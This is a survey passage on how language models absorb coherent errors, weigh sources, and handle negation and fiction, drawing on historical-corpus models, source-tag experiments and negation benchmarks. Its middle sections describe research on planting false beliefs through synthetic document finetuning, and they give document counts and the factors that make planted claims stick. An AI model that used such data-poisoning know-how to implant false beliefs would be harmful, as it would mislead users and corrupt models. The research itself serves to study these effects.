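Historical text is a natural case of coherent error, because the writers of a period share many mistakes and the corrections come too late to be in the corpus. Several groups have trained models on such text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931.

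Both groups measured how surprising their models found short descriptions of historical events:

surprise = total of −log₂ p over the description / length of the description in bytes

TypewriterLM's surprise starts to rise for events shortly before 1913 and stays higher for later ones, while a modern Llama model's surprise is roughly flat across the centuries. Talkie's surprise is highest for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues also asked TypewriterLM what each event was and when it happened. Its best version answered correctly for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it.

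These tests show what the models have not read, not whether they believe the errors of their time. A model can find a description of the Moon landing surprising without believing that people will never reach the Moon. Surprise closely follows the sources, as Liu (2026) shows in *Lüshi-1840*. Liu trained a model on Chinese books selected as written before 1840, but its surprise was already rising for events in the 1820s, because most of the court chronicles in its corpus stop in 1820. In a smaller version of the model, surprise relative to a modern model was 33% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. Adding later court records to the corpus cut this to 16%.

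*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing period views. It takes 866 questions and their answers mostly from texts published between 1831 and 1930, and tests whether models assign the real answers a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that required filling gaps in period text, Talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than Talkie. Those models have learned modern science and history, so a model can give a convincing period answer without believing it.

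There is some evidence that Talkie holds period attitudes. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete sentences with a moral verdict and a reason, including one about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for the family. They sampled its answers repeatedly and favoured the position it took most often. After predicting these answers, participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.5 to 4.7 out of 7. Ratings barely changed among people who did the same task with a modern model. But these answers are moral verdicts rather than factual errors, and Yakura and colleagues caution that such a model extends surviving writing, which may not match what most people believed. The Decoder, a technology news site, shows one answer in which Talkie calls a second world war unlikely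 because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but this is a failed forecast rather than a false belief about the period.

An astronomy experiment points the other way. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a 110-million-parameter model on general text without astronomy, then finetuned it mainly on works by Ptolemy, Aristotle and others who put the Earth at the centre. The share of its answers that clearly placed the Earth at the centre fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, while the share with no clear position rose from 41% to 54%. This is weak evidence because about 94% of the model's answers were only partly coherent.

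De Bernardis also finetuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much stronger model that had already learned modern astronomy, on the same old texts. The model then explained the sky with celestial spheres and epicycles far more often, but the proportion of these old-style answers that put the Earth at the centre stayed fairly stable. The finetuning changed how the model described the planets more than which theory it supported.

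A direct test would ask a period model about claims that most writers of its time accepted and that we now know to be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses lists of such claims to probe modern models that play historical figures, and the same lists would suit TypewriterLM. For example, researchers could ask it what causes cholera, then check whether it attributes the disease to bad air when advising a town on its drains, and whether it changes its answer when a user objects. Most of its corpus dates from 1800 to 1900, and doctors did not widely accept that germs cause disease until towards the end of that period. Krestnikov's results on unequal frequencies suggest that the model would give bad air as the cause if that explanation is the more common one in its corpus. Researchers should ask a modern model of similar ability the same questions, such as the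 web-trained twin that Levine and colleagues built for Talkie, because a weak model gets many things wrong whatever century its text comes from.

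## Do models learn more from reliable sources?

In most of Krestnikov's tests, models did not favor correct answers over coherent errors, but nothing in the corpus showed who had written each solution. Real text usually contains clues to its source, such as the name of a website, the writing style or the other claims on the page. A model could use these clues to discount bad sources. Experiments with artificial sources show that models can learn to do this, though the effect is small. In a test with more realistic documents, credible names and institutions made almost no difference.

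### How training could favour a source

Suppose a website answers a series of yes-or-no questions that other documents in the corpus also answer. A model with no information about the questions gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and its average loss on the other documents' answers is about 0.69. If it absorbs the site's claims, it gives the site's answers a probability of 0.9. Its average loss then falls to about 0.22 if the other documents agree with the site 95% of the time, but rises to about 1.20 if they agree only half the time. The model's loss is therefore lowest if it absorbs claims from the first kind of site and ignores those from the second.

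A reliable source in this sense is one whose claims help predict other text, whether or not those claims are true. A conspiracy forum would qualify if enough other pages repeated its claims.

Each training step only improves the model's prediction of the current text, so training does not directly aim to make models learn more from reliable sources. For a model to favour one source, earlier training would have to leave it in a state where learning a page from that source changes its answers elsewhere more than learning a page from another source does. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that this can happen. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call this kind implicit because ordinary training produces it without being designed to.

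### An experiment with two tags

The researchers chose 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string of characters. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They also wrote definitions that linked a string to a name. Each definition began with a tag, also a random string, so no tag looked more reliable than another. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, the tag "qwerty" introduces the claim that xyz is Cleopatra.

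In the first stage, the researchers finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on documents that each contained either a definition or a question with its answer. Definitions tagged as reliable were always consistent with the answers, and those tagged as unreliable never were. If a reliable definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, another document would say that xyz was a queen. An unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates, while another document said that abc lived in the United Kingdom.

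In the second stage, they finetuned the model on definitions of new strings, some with each tag, and included no questions. Nothing in this data rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When they then asked about the new strings, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked only for the name a string stood for.

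The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with these than with the reliable tag, a result that does not fit the others and that the researchers could not explain. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the third.

They also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was true. The model ignored the tags when each was right half the time, and the gap grew as the tags became more predictive. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the answered questions contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. A model that learned from real text in this way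 would pick up a good source's occasional errors along with its facts.

### Why the tags might work

One possible explanation involves gradients. The gradient of a document lists how the loss on it would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Training on a definition moves the weights against its gradient, which affects the loss on a related question roughly as follows:

fall in the question's loss ≈ learning rate × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

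The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this after the first stage, using definitions and questions the model had not yet seen. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

This describes what the first stage changed, but not why. Some theory suggests that training in small batches favours aligned gradients, and larger batches weakened the effect until it almost disappeared. But the model's answers also got worse overall, so the test is inconclusive.

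Another possibility is that the model stores definitions with different tags in different places and learns to retrieve mainly from the useful place. It probably does not look up the tag when it answers. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations on a question could not identify which tag had introduced the string.

The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared weakly in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. All the data were artificial, so the experiment shows that models can learn to favour a source but doesn't establish whether they do so with real sources such as newspapers and forums.

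### Truthful and untruthful personas

A corpus contains too many writers for a model to judge each one, and most write about only a few subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group similar writers. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. A model could represent such writers as one "persona" and expect a new text in the same style to make the same sort of claims. If truthful writers resemble each other, this would let a model separate true claims from false ones without labels.

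The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They first trained a classifier to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only Alpaca's activations while it processed the question. The classifier scored about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, better than guessing. So something about the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it, influences whether the answer will be true.

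They then finetuned Alpaca on answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 20%. Learning that blood type does not affect personality doesn't help a model answer questions about climate, so any improvement on new questions should come from a general change in behaviour. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. For comparison, they finetuned separate copies of Alpaca on two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

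| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The large gain on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can improve on that test just by learning to answer "no" more often. On BIG-bench, the gain was 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. The score fell 23 points after training on false answers, which is better evidence of a general switch between truthful and untruthful answers.

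Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations to test where personas come from. Each equation began with a label for its writer, and each of the four operators had a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Truthful writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful writers used it at most 20% of the time. Some writers never used one of the operators in the training data, and the researchers tested which meaning the models predicted for that operator in equations with those writers' labels.

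When the corpus contained writers who were truthful about everything, the model predicted true answers about the fourth operator from a new writer who was truthful about the other three. In a second corpus, each of the main writers was truthful about a different pair of operators. There, the model predicted false answers about the fourth operator from the most truthful new writer, because the writer whom this new writer most resembled was wrong about that operator. Personas therefore help only if people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others, or at least write alike.

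The researchers picked the "true" meaning of each operator at random, so the model could not tell which group was right. It learned that there were two groups and which writers belonged to each. This agrees with Krestnikov's results on coherent errors. Something else, such as finetuning, has to make the model answer as the truthful group would.

In implicit meta-learning, Krasheninnikov's model made less use of claims from the unreliable source. In the equation experiment with personas, by contrast, classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one.

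### How deeply a model can believe a planted claim

Neither experiment used anything like ordinary web pages, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document finetuning, which finetunes a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, suggested ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them.

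For each claim, they finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The 24 false claims spanned four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
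| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They measured belief depth with three tests. The first two closely match the working definition of a model belief.

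- Generality: does the model use the claim when nobody mentions it? If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers ask it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness: does it keep the claim under pressure? They tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to find the errors in a text that states the claim, or have another model argue against it for four turns.
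- Internal representation: do the model's activations for the claim look like those for true statements? A truth probe, which is a classifier trained on statements known to be true or false, gives the answer.

For comparison, they also tried stating the claim persuasively in the prompt and editing specific weights. Prompting worked at first, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Weight editing mostly failed. Claims planted with synthetic documents usually passed all three tests, except for the egregious ones. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference, and the model changed its mind while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

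Models trained on egregiously false claims behaved inconsistently. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Under the working definition, the model did not fully believe the law.

The probe results also depended on plausibility. The ordinary truth probe classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to find any consistent difference between them. It missed the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but detected the less plausible ones. The probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as frequent words of surprise, rather than disbelief in the model.

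### What made the claims stick

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models usually began to believe the claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, models asked directly mostly accepted the subtle claims and those about earlier events, while belief in the egregious claims kept increasing with more documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant gibberish, perhaps partly because it contradicted nothing their models had learned.

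For plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on a larger set, but this was not true for egregious claims. Acceptance of one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained on 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 once. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for the model to repeat a claim, but it used the claim in indirect reasoning much more after training on many kinds of document.

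The best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave the false version of a claim when choosing between it and the true version. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

To test whether the source mattered, they took the finished set of documents and made four new versions:

- one that attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions
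- one that used believable but invented names
- one that removed all affiliations and signs of credibility
- one that replaced technical language with everyday words

The first three versions worked about equally well. Everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so we can't tell which change was responsible. Clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more than realism.

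### Do these results conflict?

Slocum and colleagues ran the credibility test because of the tag experiment, but the two results seem to conflict. In the tag experiment, a random string changed how much a model learned, while in the credibility test, the names of famous institutions had almost no effect on a different model. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

The tag experiment gave the model thousands of examples showing which tag to trust. Slocum and colleagues instead relied on what the model had learned about institutions during pretraining, where the evidence is much less consistent. A respected university's name also appears in hoaxes, jokes and adverts, so it may not be a dependable sign that a claim will agree with other text. In the tag experiment, the gap shrank as the tags became less dependable.

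Repetition also differed greatly between the experiments. In the tag experiment, the model saw one definition of each new string ten times, while Slocum's models saw 40,000 documents that all agreed. Once a model accepts a claim almost every time, a more credible source can't raise its acceptance rate much. Acceptance of the egregious claims had more room to rise, but the published comparison does not show a strong effect of credibility for those claims either.

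Finally, the names were only one clue to the source. If models group writers by style and content, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, changing only a university's name in a document would leave most of the persona intact. The weaker effect of everyday language loosely fits this idea, as does the finding that a model trained in chats to pretend a claim was true did not come to believe it.

The results are therefore compatible, but they give little reason to expect ordinary pretraining to filter out bad sources. A fairer test would use perhaps 2,000 documents per claim, a number at which belief is only starting to form, and have a credible and a disreputable source contradict each other.

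Models do consider sources in some other settings. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) put conflicting documents about invented facts in the prompt and found that models consistently preferred sources with a reputation for credibility. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models still had difficulty judging sources in a prompt. It suggests that training offers little practice, because models seldom see several documents on the same subject together. To notice a contradiction, they have to compare a document with what they already know, which isn't clearly linked to its sources.

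A model may also recognise a poor source and learn from it anyway. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using the judgement. The second problem occurred in Slocum's experiments. When asked, the original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

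### Labelling each document with its source

Developers normally remove web addresses before pretraining, so the model can only infer the source from the text. Several groups have tried adding the address to the start of each document. They exclude it from the loss, so the model can use the address but is not trained to predict it.

An early experiment with artificial data suggests why this might help. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on a mixture in which one-eighth of the text was useful biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest was junk biographies of so many other people that hardly any appeared twice. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the loss was only a factor of 2. With the token, models needed 300 repetitions to store as much as they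 did from 100 without junk. The models learned from the training data alone that the token marked text worth remembering. Because the junk was useless rather than false, the experiment didn't test whether models can learn which text is true.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried the idea on real web text. They put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

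Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from that exact method, possibly because they used different data and tests. But when they mixed documents with and without full web addresses throughout training, their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Labelling documents with a rough score for educational quality did not help, but scores about ten times finer did in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The table shows average results on general knowledge and reasoning tests, in percent. The two groups used different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

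| Experiment | Label on each document | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Site name | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | Random string for each site | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | Topic, in two or three words | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Full web address | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | Rough quality score | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Fine quality score | 46.7 | 47.3 |

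The gains were small, about one point, and appeared only under some conditions. Web addresses helped when the test prompt included five solved examples, but hardly at all without them (46.9% against 46.7%). Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found the same pattern with artificial grammars, where labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer which kind of source the prompt resembled.

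The table gives some support to the idea that labels help models group related documents, a simpler explanation than models learning which sources to trust. Random strings worked as well as real site names, so the benefit can't come from the sites' reputations. A model could still learn each string's reliability from the documents that carry it, as Krasheninnikov's model did with its tags. But topic labels, which carry little information about reliability, worked just as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to useful sources, or may organise what they learn better when they can tell which documents belong together. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

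The closest measure of truthfulness is a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, which rose from 35.2% to 38.5% when the model was trained with site names. An ordinary model trained on 50% more text scored 37.8%, so most of the gain may come from learning more efficiently rather than from discounting false claims. Each method also had only one training run.

Including the source label in the prompt does affect a model's answers. Gao's model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when each question was preceded by the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, compared with 53.6% with the message board 4chan's address and 54.7% with no address. The model had evidently learned to associate different sites with different text. The trivia site may have helped partly because its pages look like quiz questions, but the result also suggests that a model can learn from a poor source without repeating its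 claims everywhere.

Researchers could test whether labels protect a model from false claims by putting the same false claim in two models' training data, under the address of a usually reliable site for one model and an often unreliable site for the other. They could then ask both models about the claim without giving an address. None of these pretraining experiments did this.

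## What do models learn from denials, quotations and fiction?

A label giving a document's source doesn't identify which of its sentences the writer believes. A reliable newspaper denies rumours, quotes people who are wrong and reviews novels. To learn correctly from such text, a model has to take in the writer's attitude to a claim as well as the claim. Models partly do this with text in a prompt. Adding "not" usually moves their predictions in the right direction, but often too little to change the answer. What they learn from denials during training is a separate question, and the training loss gives some reason to expect errors.

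### Recording who said it

Programs that extract facts from text had this problem long before chatbots. *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction* (Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "Early astronomers believed that the earth is the center of the universe." Two existing programs, ReVerb and WOE, ignored the first four words and recorded the astronomers' belief as a fact.

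The researchers' own program, OLLIE, stores the same claim with an extra field:

claim: (the earth; be the center of; the universe)
attributed to: (believe; early astronomers)

To fill in the field, OLLIE first works out the grammar of the sentence. If the claim is the object of another verb, the program checks for that verb in a list of verbs of saying and thinking. "Believed" is on the list, so OLLIE saves the verb and its subject. It treats conditions similarly, keeping the "if" clause attached to the prediction in "If he wins five key states, Romney will be elected President." For other doubtful contexts, a classifier lowers the program's confidence in the claim.

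In a test on 300 sentences from news, Wikipedia and a biology textbook, OLLIE extracted a claim with an attribution from 6% of them. The attribution field corrected an error in 55% of those claims and introduced one in 3%. Context that OLLIE missed still accounted for about 14% of its errors. The field doesn't show whether a claim is true, since it could contain either "early astronomers believed" or "most astronomers believe". Because OLLIE analyses one sentence at a time, it would also miss a warning in the previous sentence.

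If a language model retains who made a claim, it stores that information in the same weights as the claim, not in a separate field. Training encourages it to retain the source only where doing so helps it predict text.

### What a denial teaches, word by word

The next few paragraphs are an analysis of the training loss with invented numbers, not a report of measurements.

Suppose a newspaper writes, "Marlow did not steal the necklace." Pretraining on this sentence teaches a model to predict "steal" after "Marlow did not" and "necklace" after "Marlow did not steal the". This makes both words more probable in a sentence about Marlow, and it never directly trains the model to predict "Marlow is innocent". But "not" comes before both words, so the model could in principle learn them only as part of a denial.

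Suppose the newspaper writes, "The following is false. Marlow stole the necklace." The second sentence is worded exactly like an accusation. The warning is also further from the word "necklace", and in a long article it could be several paragraphs away. If the developer cuts long documents into pieces for training, the warning and the claim may be separated.

A warning that a claim is false may not help the model predict the claim itself. People mostly deny what somebody has alleged, so Marlow's accusers and defenders will both write about a necklace. Suppose "necklace" follows "Marlow stole the" 80% of the time, both in accusations and in sentences that carry the warning. A model that ignores the warning and always gives "necklace" a probability of 0.8 then has the lowest possible loss on that word. The warning helps only with other words, such as those describing an arrest or an alibi later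 in the article.

A very simple model shows how a labelled claim could affect predictions where there is no label:

log-odds of "necklace" = starting value + a + b (with the label)
log-odds of "necklace" = starting value + a (without the label)

Here a is what the model learns about Marlow in general, and b is what it learns about Marlow in labelled text. Both start at zero. Each labelled sentence raises a and b equally, because the loss depends only on their sum. If training on labelled sentences raises the probability of "necklace" from 1% to 80%, a and b each reach about 3. The probability without the label is then about 17%, so the model has partly learned the accusation even though it appeared only in text labelled false.

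Real models have billions of weights, and real corpora contain other sentences about Marlow, so the true carry-over could be much larger or smaller. A related experiment, in which a marker introduced false claims instead of denying them, provides some evidence of carry-over. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents that treated false claims as true, each preceded by a tag stating the claim. They wanted the model to accept whatever the tag contained and to behave normally without a tag.

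Training on these documents alone also strongly affected the model's behaviour when no tag was present. The researchers therefore added ordinary questions and answers, some with no tag and some with an empty or irrelevant one. The model still came to believe false claims without the tag unless they kept the learning rate low. A model can apparently tie a claim to its context, but it may also need examples from outside that context to learn where the claim doesn't apply.

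The experiment is also relevant to quotation. When the original model went along with a false claim in the tag, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. After training, it often presented such claims as its own knowledge, including claims it had not been trained on. Given a tag with a false history of Apple, it wrote, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". On simple questions, the share of answers that used the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The researchers intended this, so it doesn't show that models lose track of sources by accident. But the training documents asserted their claims without mentioning the tag, and the model learned to do the same.

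Human memory can fail in a similar way. Someone who reads a leaflet that calls a claim a myth may later find the claim familiar but forget the warning. That reader understood the warning at the time, though, whereas a model may never have firmly learned to connect the warning with the claim.

### Birds cannot fly

Researchers have mostly studied denials by putting them in the prompt. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added a negation to fill-in-the-blank facts. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". It also filled in "Moscow" both for where Anatoly Alexine was born and for where he was not born. In the largest group of facts, adding the negation did not change the larger BERT model's first choice 45% of the time, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model. BERT also preferred "bird" to "tree"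 after "A robin is not a".

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues used a program to detect negations in several large collections of English text (*An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, 2020).

| Text | Sentences containing a negation |
|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9% |
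| Film reviews | 29.0% |
| Books | 28.5% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4% |
| Book reviews | 22.6% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% |

The table doesn't cover the web pages that make up most of a modern corpus, but negation is clearly common in most kinds of writing. It is much rarer in picture descriptions, at 1.2% in SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions. This fits the earlier finding that caption writers seldom mention what is absent.

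Writers have little reason to deny a claim that nobody believes, such as that Einstein was born in Madrid. A corpus can therefore contain many negations but almost none of the sentences in Kassner and Schütze's test.

Their follow-up experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. If a subject was good, for example, the corpus could state both that it "is good" and that it "is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they held back either all the positive sentences or all the negative ones. The model completed 90% of the sentences in its corpus correctly, but only 20% of those held back, although the rest of the corpus implied the answers. When the researchers finetuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it got every one right. Classifying a sentence differs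 from completing one, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but seeing "not" often did not teach this small model what the word does.

Hossain and colleagues found another reason why models might not learn negation. They read 300 pairs of sentences, all containing negations, from three datasets for training and testing models on whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the negation would not have changed the correct answer in about half of the pairs from two datasets and three quarters of those from the third, so a model could ignore "not" and still do fairly well.

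Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that "Birds cannot fly" is a bad test. People write it about ostriches, in multiple-choice questions, or as a sarcastic reply to an absurd claim. They have far less reason to write that birds cannot breastfeed, even though that is true. So a model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may be predicting text accurately. This is similar to the green banana example, because what people deny depends on what somebody might otherwise think.

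They instead supplied some context, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to". To make the test harder, they chose the disliked activity from the model's predictions of what a printer called Jessica would enjoy. The best model, a version of RoBERTa they had trained further on Wikipedia sentences, wrongly repeated the activity about 8% of the time. It wasn't simply avoiding repetition, because it repeated the activity about 52% of the time when the first sentence instead said that the person tries to do it as often as possible. Leaving out "however" made little difference.

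All but one of the models they analysed in detail responded to the negation, which is good evidence that the earlier tests understated what these models could do. But inserting an unrelated sentence about the weather between the denial and the blank raised the best model's error rate to about 30%. If one sentence can weaken a denial that much, a warning at the top of a long article may have little effect on how such a model processes the end. Newer models handle long texts far better, so the 30% figure is out of date.

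### Recent models

Models from the last few years still have trouble with short negated prompts. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was plain, and the other contained a negation, as in "An animal that cannot fly is a". Given two possible answers, the models preferred the right one on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would get 50%.

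They also found that the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. But a model can respond strongly to the negation and still give the wrong answer. For example, it might favour "bird" over "dog" by 100 to 1 after "can fly" and by 3 to 1 after "cannot fly".

Much of the problem lay in the models' later layers, the last stages of their computation. Attention (the mechanism that moves information from one word's position to another) strengthened simple associations there, such as the one between flying and birds. Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. The researchers used the same prompts to choose where to start blocking in each model, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. They traced the models' reliance on such associations to pretraining, where the associations usually help to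 predict the next word.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, included commercial models in a larger test. They added "not", "never" or similar words to questions from six existing benchmarks, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They then counted how often a model repeated its answer after the negation, using only questions it had answered correctly in their original form.

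| Model | Correct on the original questions | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

Llama can't process images, so its averages leave out two of the benchmarks. The larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that earlier research found flat or worsening results as models grew, except after instruction finetuning.

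Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection applies here too. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a helpful reader might take it for a typo. The failure rates may therefore be weak evidence of how models read an ordinary denial in a news article.

In the open models, the more confident a model was of its original answer, the more often it wrongly repeated that answer after the negation. People would probably show the opposite pattern, since knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain makes it easier to name a city that isn't. Yoon and colleagues did not count how often the answers appear in training text. But earlier studies found that models do better on facts that appear often in their training text, so "not" may have the least effect on the claims that people write most often.

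The two studies disagree about what happens when a model gets a negated prompt right. Yoon and colleagues found that models mainly suppress the original answer and promote a default answer of the same type, such as Paris for capital cities. Zhou and colleagues found some suppression, but more often the models built a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" led to "solid" or "liquid". The prompts may explain the difference, because ruling out gas leaves a couple of obvious answers, far fewer than ruling out Madrid does.

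The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy was very different depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues list many other forms, including verbs such as "refuse" and "deny". They also note that a statement and its negation are close in content, which causes trouble for search programs that match queries to documents by meaning. A search for the light that chlorophyll does not absorb can easily return a page about the light it does absorb.

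### Real or fictional?

A sentence from a novel rarely shows that it is fiction, so a model has to use the rest of the book or other documents to learn which people and places are invented.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether training on false documents damages this ability. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. One set of prompts paired 24 names they had invented with real things of the same type, such as orrenite with the mineral olivine. The other set paired famous fictional things with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

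They ran the test on the original model, the model from the tag experiment, and 25 copies of the original. They had finetuned each copy on 10,000 confident documents about a single false claim (synthetic document finetuning).

| Fictional names | Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for fictional things | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | One false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
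| Invented | Many claims with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | One false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous | Many claims with tags | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

Finetuning on one false claim cut the score for invented names from 0.938 to 0.620. The average probability that the models gave to "real" for an invented name rose from under 1% to 34%, but they did not become more likely to label real things as invented. The damage therefore spread well beyond the claims in the documents. The score fell less for the model trained with tags, perhaps because the tags helped to confine the false claims. But its training also included ordinary questions and documents about true facts, and either could have limited the drop.

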